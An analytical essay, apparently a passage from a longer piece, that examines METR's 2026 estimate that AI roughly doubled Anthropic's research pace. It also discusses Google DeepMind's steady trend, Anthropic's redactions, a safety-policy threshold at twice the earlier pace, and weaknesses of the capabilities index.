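The last row is included because, in later informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, people who used its most capable unreleased model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that this was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. Even if all the answers were right, the company would progress less than twice as fast, going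 by the first column.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in the progress of its AI capabilities and found no significant one. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more compute and more investment in its organisation.

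A few weeks later, one of the laboratory's leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, using the term loosely to mean AI that helps build its successors.

Things may have changed between the two statements, but both can also be true at once. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort each year to keep the same pace. AI could supply that extra effort, and the trend would still look steady. The October finding is therefore good evidence that Google DeepMind had not accelerated much, but weaker evidence that AI was contributing little. Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't show how much AI was contributing, because it included no measurement.

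### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the effect from outside. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

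They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to stop it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists the records they could use, including test scores of unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in training, compute by area, headcount, counts of code, spending on agents, and internal documents about research that agents had done by themselves. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

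The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
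| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

In one year, Anthropic made 1.9 times as much progress as it would have at its earlier rate. METR's staff hadn't expected this. Because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, they had thought a marked acceleration would need a remarkable increase in some other input. They still disagreed after seeing the evidence, though most of those on the project settled on a speedup of about two times.

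Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, among them three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at the public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but they cover only a few months, and a second single jump would also raise all the latest points on the graph.

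The result for all developers casts the most doubt on the headline figure. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their recorded scores, in which case the old rate was higher than it appeared or the starting level was wrong. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR did not determine which explanation was right.

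### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI's 80% share of the increase is 0.8. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. In the production function above, this requires an uplift of 2.8 if σ is 1, or 5 if σ is 0.5. Both are roughly consistent with the staff's own March estimate of 4 and with the higher values implied by the growth in code. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but equal weights for labour and compute were only an assumption, and the figures could easily disagree with other weights.

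Much of the argument for the 80% consists of ruling out other explanations. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but would not explain why it has lasted. That is reasonable for a single breakthrough, but less convincing if several smaller causes followed one another, as often happens in research.

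The timing is also a difficulty. The trend line steepens in October 2025, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. AI therefore can't be assumed to have caused the change. For AI to explain the faster pace since then, it must have replaced the other causes at about the time they faded. METR does think that AI's contribution grew during the year, and the rising use of agents at Anthropic and OpenAI fits with this. But agent use and test scores could also have risen over the same twelve months if something else, such as better training data, had driven the scores.

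No one knows how fast research would have progressed without AI. Comparing the new pace with the old one assumes that the old pace would have continued. If the pace doubled from 1.0 to 2.0 but would have fallen to 0.8 without AI, then AI added 1.2, more than the whole increase of 1.0.

The interviews suggest that AI plays a large role, but mainly as an assistant. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. Some described "signs of life", early indications that it might soon do so.

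METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress in the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the supply of new algorithms, compute for training, compute for experiments, or data. This doesn't fit easily with the views of Forethought's interviewees, who expected compute for experiments to become the main limit, although they were imagining 900 times as much labour rather than today's level. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view.

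### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say that evidence had been removed and which conclusions this affected.

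Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said Anthropic would publish in the following weeks its own analysis of its pace of progress.

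Despite the redactions, readers can see the estimate based on AECI, its interval and the alternatives, but they mostly have to trust METR on the 80% figure and the missing bottlenecks. Full disclosure might not have settled those two points, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

METR disclosed other reasons for caution. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR depends on companies for access, and notes that criticising redactions could reduce that access. Anthropic's interest is unclear. It was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress attracts investors, but rapid progress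 also triggers its safety commitments.

### A threshold at twice the pace

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it applies when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when AI could plausibly be the cause. By then, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. These commitments explain why the difference between 1.9 and 2 received so much attention.

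In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company admitted that the speedup might plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. It concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

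In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

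No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2 when the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A company with a commitment tied to a threshold of 2 can always argue that it is slightly below, so it would make more sense to act well before the central estimate reaches 2.

### Doubts about the index

METR's figure applies to well-specified tasks. Ramez Naam argues that time horizons greatly overstate AI's ability to do real work, and his objection therefore applies to this index too. Research inside a laboratory involves vague goals, old code, missing documentation and colleagues who disagree, and benchmarks capture little of this. Part of the acceleration may also come from more training on tasks that can be scored automatically.

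Naam's argument is weaker against the claim that something sped up. Benchmarks also overstated real ability before October 2025, and a constant overstatement would not affect the ratio of the two rates. The objection succeeds only if the gap between benchmarks and real work has widened, which METR thinks is possible. But METR also saw some evidence that growth in AECI has at times understated the growth in real-world effects.

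The construction of the index causes a separate problem. Epoch AI's version assumes that a model with capability C scores

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. It then finds the values that best fit all the known scores, which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. But the curve is almost flat near the top. With α equal to 1, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to 0.08 units of capability, whereas a rise from 95% to 97% corresponds to 0.53. A couple of mislabelled questions can therefore shift the estimate for a very strong model more than six times as far as they would for an average one. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so its newest models, on which the finding depends most, are probably the hardest to place.

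The old rate is uncertain too. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the early years were unusually slow for Anthropic and 13 points a year would have been normal, the ratio falls to about 1.5 without any change in recent progress. METR lists an unusually slow start among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

These possible errors make the size of the speed-up doubtful, but it would take several of them together to eliminate it. Even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates was slightly above 1. The result also exceeded some well-informed forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

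Extrapolations from the result are much less certain. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple projection leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, each gain in capability must raise the pace again by a similar proportion. Whether it does depends on the return to research effort, and one year of data from one company isn't enough to determine that return.

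### Measures that would settle more

It would be useful for laboratories to publish how fast their training becomes more efficient, measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of error. This measure lacks the ceiling that benchmarks have, and it separates better methods from larger budgets. Anthropic gave METR such data and then redacted the estimates. McCandlish's worry about handing rivals a road map is a good reason to hide the methods, but a yearly growth rate, perhaps published after a delay, would reveal far less. The rate would still miss improvements in post-training, which have no equally simple measure.

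To separate AI's effect from other causes, a laboratory would need to vary the use of AI deliberately. It could pick teams at random to work with last year's model for a month, then compare their progress with the other teams'. METR's second developer trial suggests that many people would resent being given the older model, but an employer can assign tools more easily than an outside researcher can recruit volunteers. A month of slower work would be expensive. A company also has few teams to compare, so the experiment could detect only a fairly large effect.

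Records of time and money would be easier to collect. Chan and colleagues propose tracking, among other things, how researchers divide their time and how much of a company's research spending goes to capital, such as computing, rather than staff. If Amdahl's law is limiting a laboratory, its staff should spend more hours choosing and checking work as they spend fewer coding. If the same amount of research takes fewer hours of every kind, AI is also speeding up the tasks that would otherwise be bottlenecks.

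People outside the companies can look for the effects of AI in public records of discoveries. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined such records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery. Anyone can check these records, and they don't depend on benchmarks. But they lag behind what the companies have internally, and a jump in discoveries may only mean that people have applied more computing power to old problems.

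OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. This tracking wouldn't be much use unless the companies agreed on definitions. OpenAI currently counts an agent that completes a day's work after one correction as a success, while Anthropic counts it as a failure.
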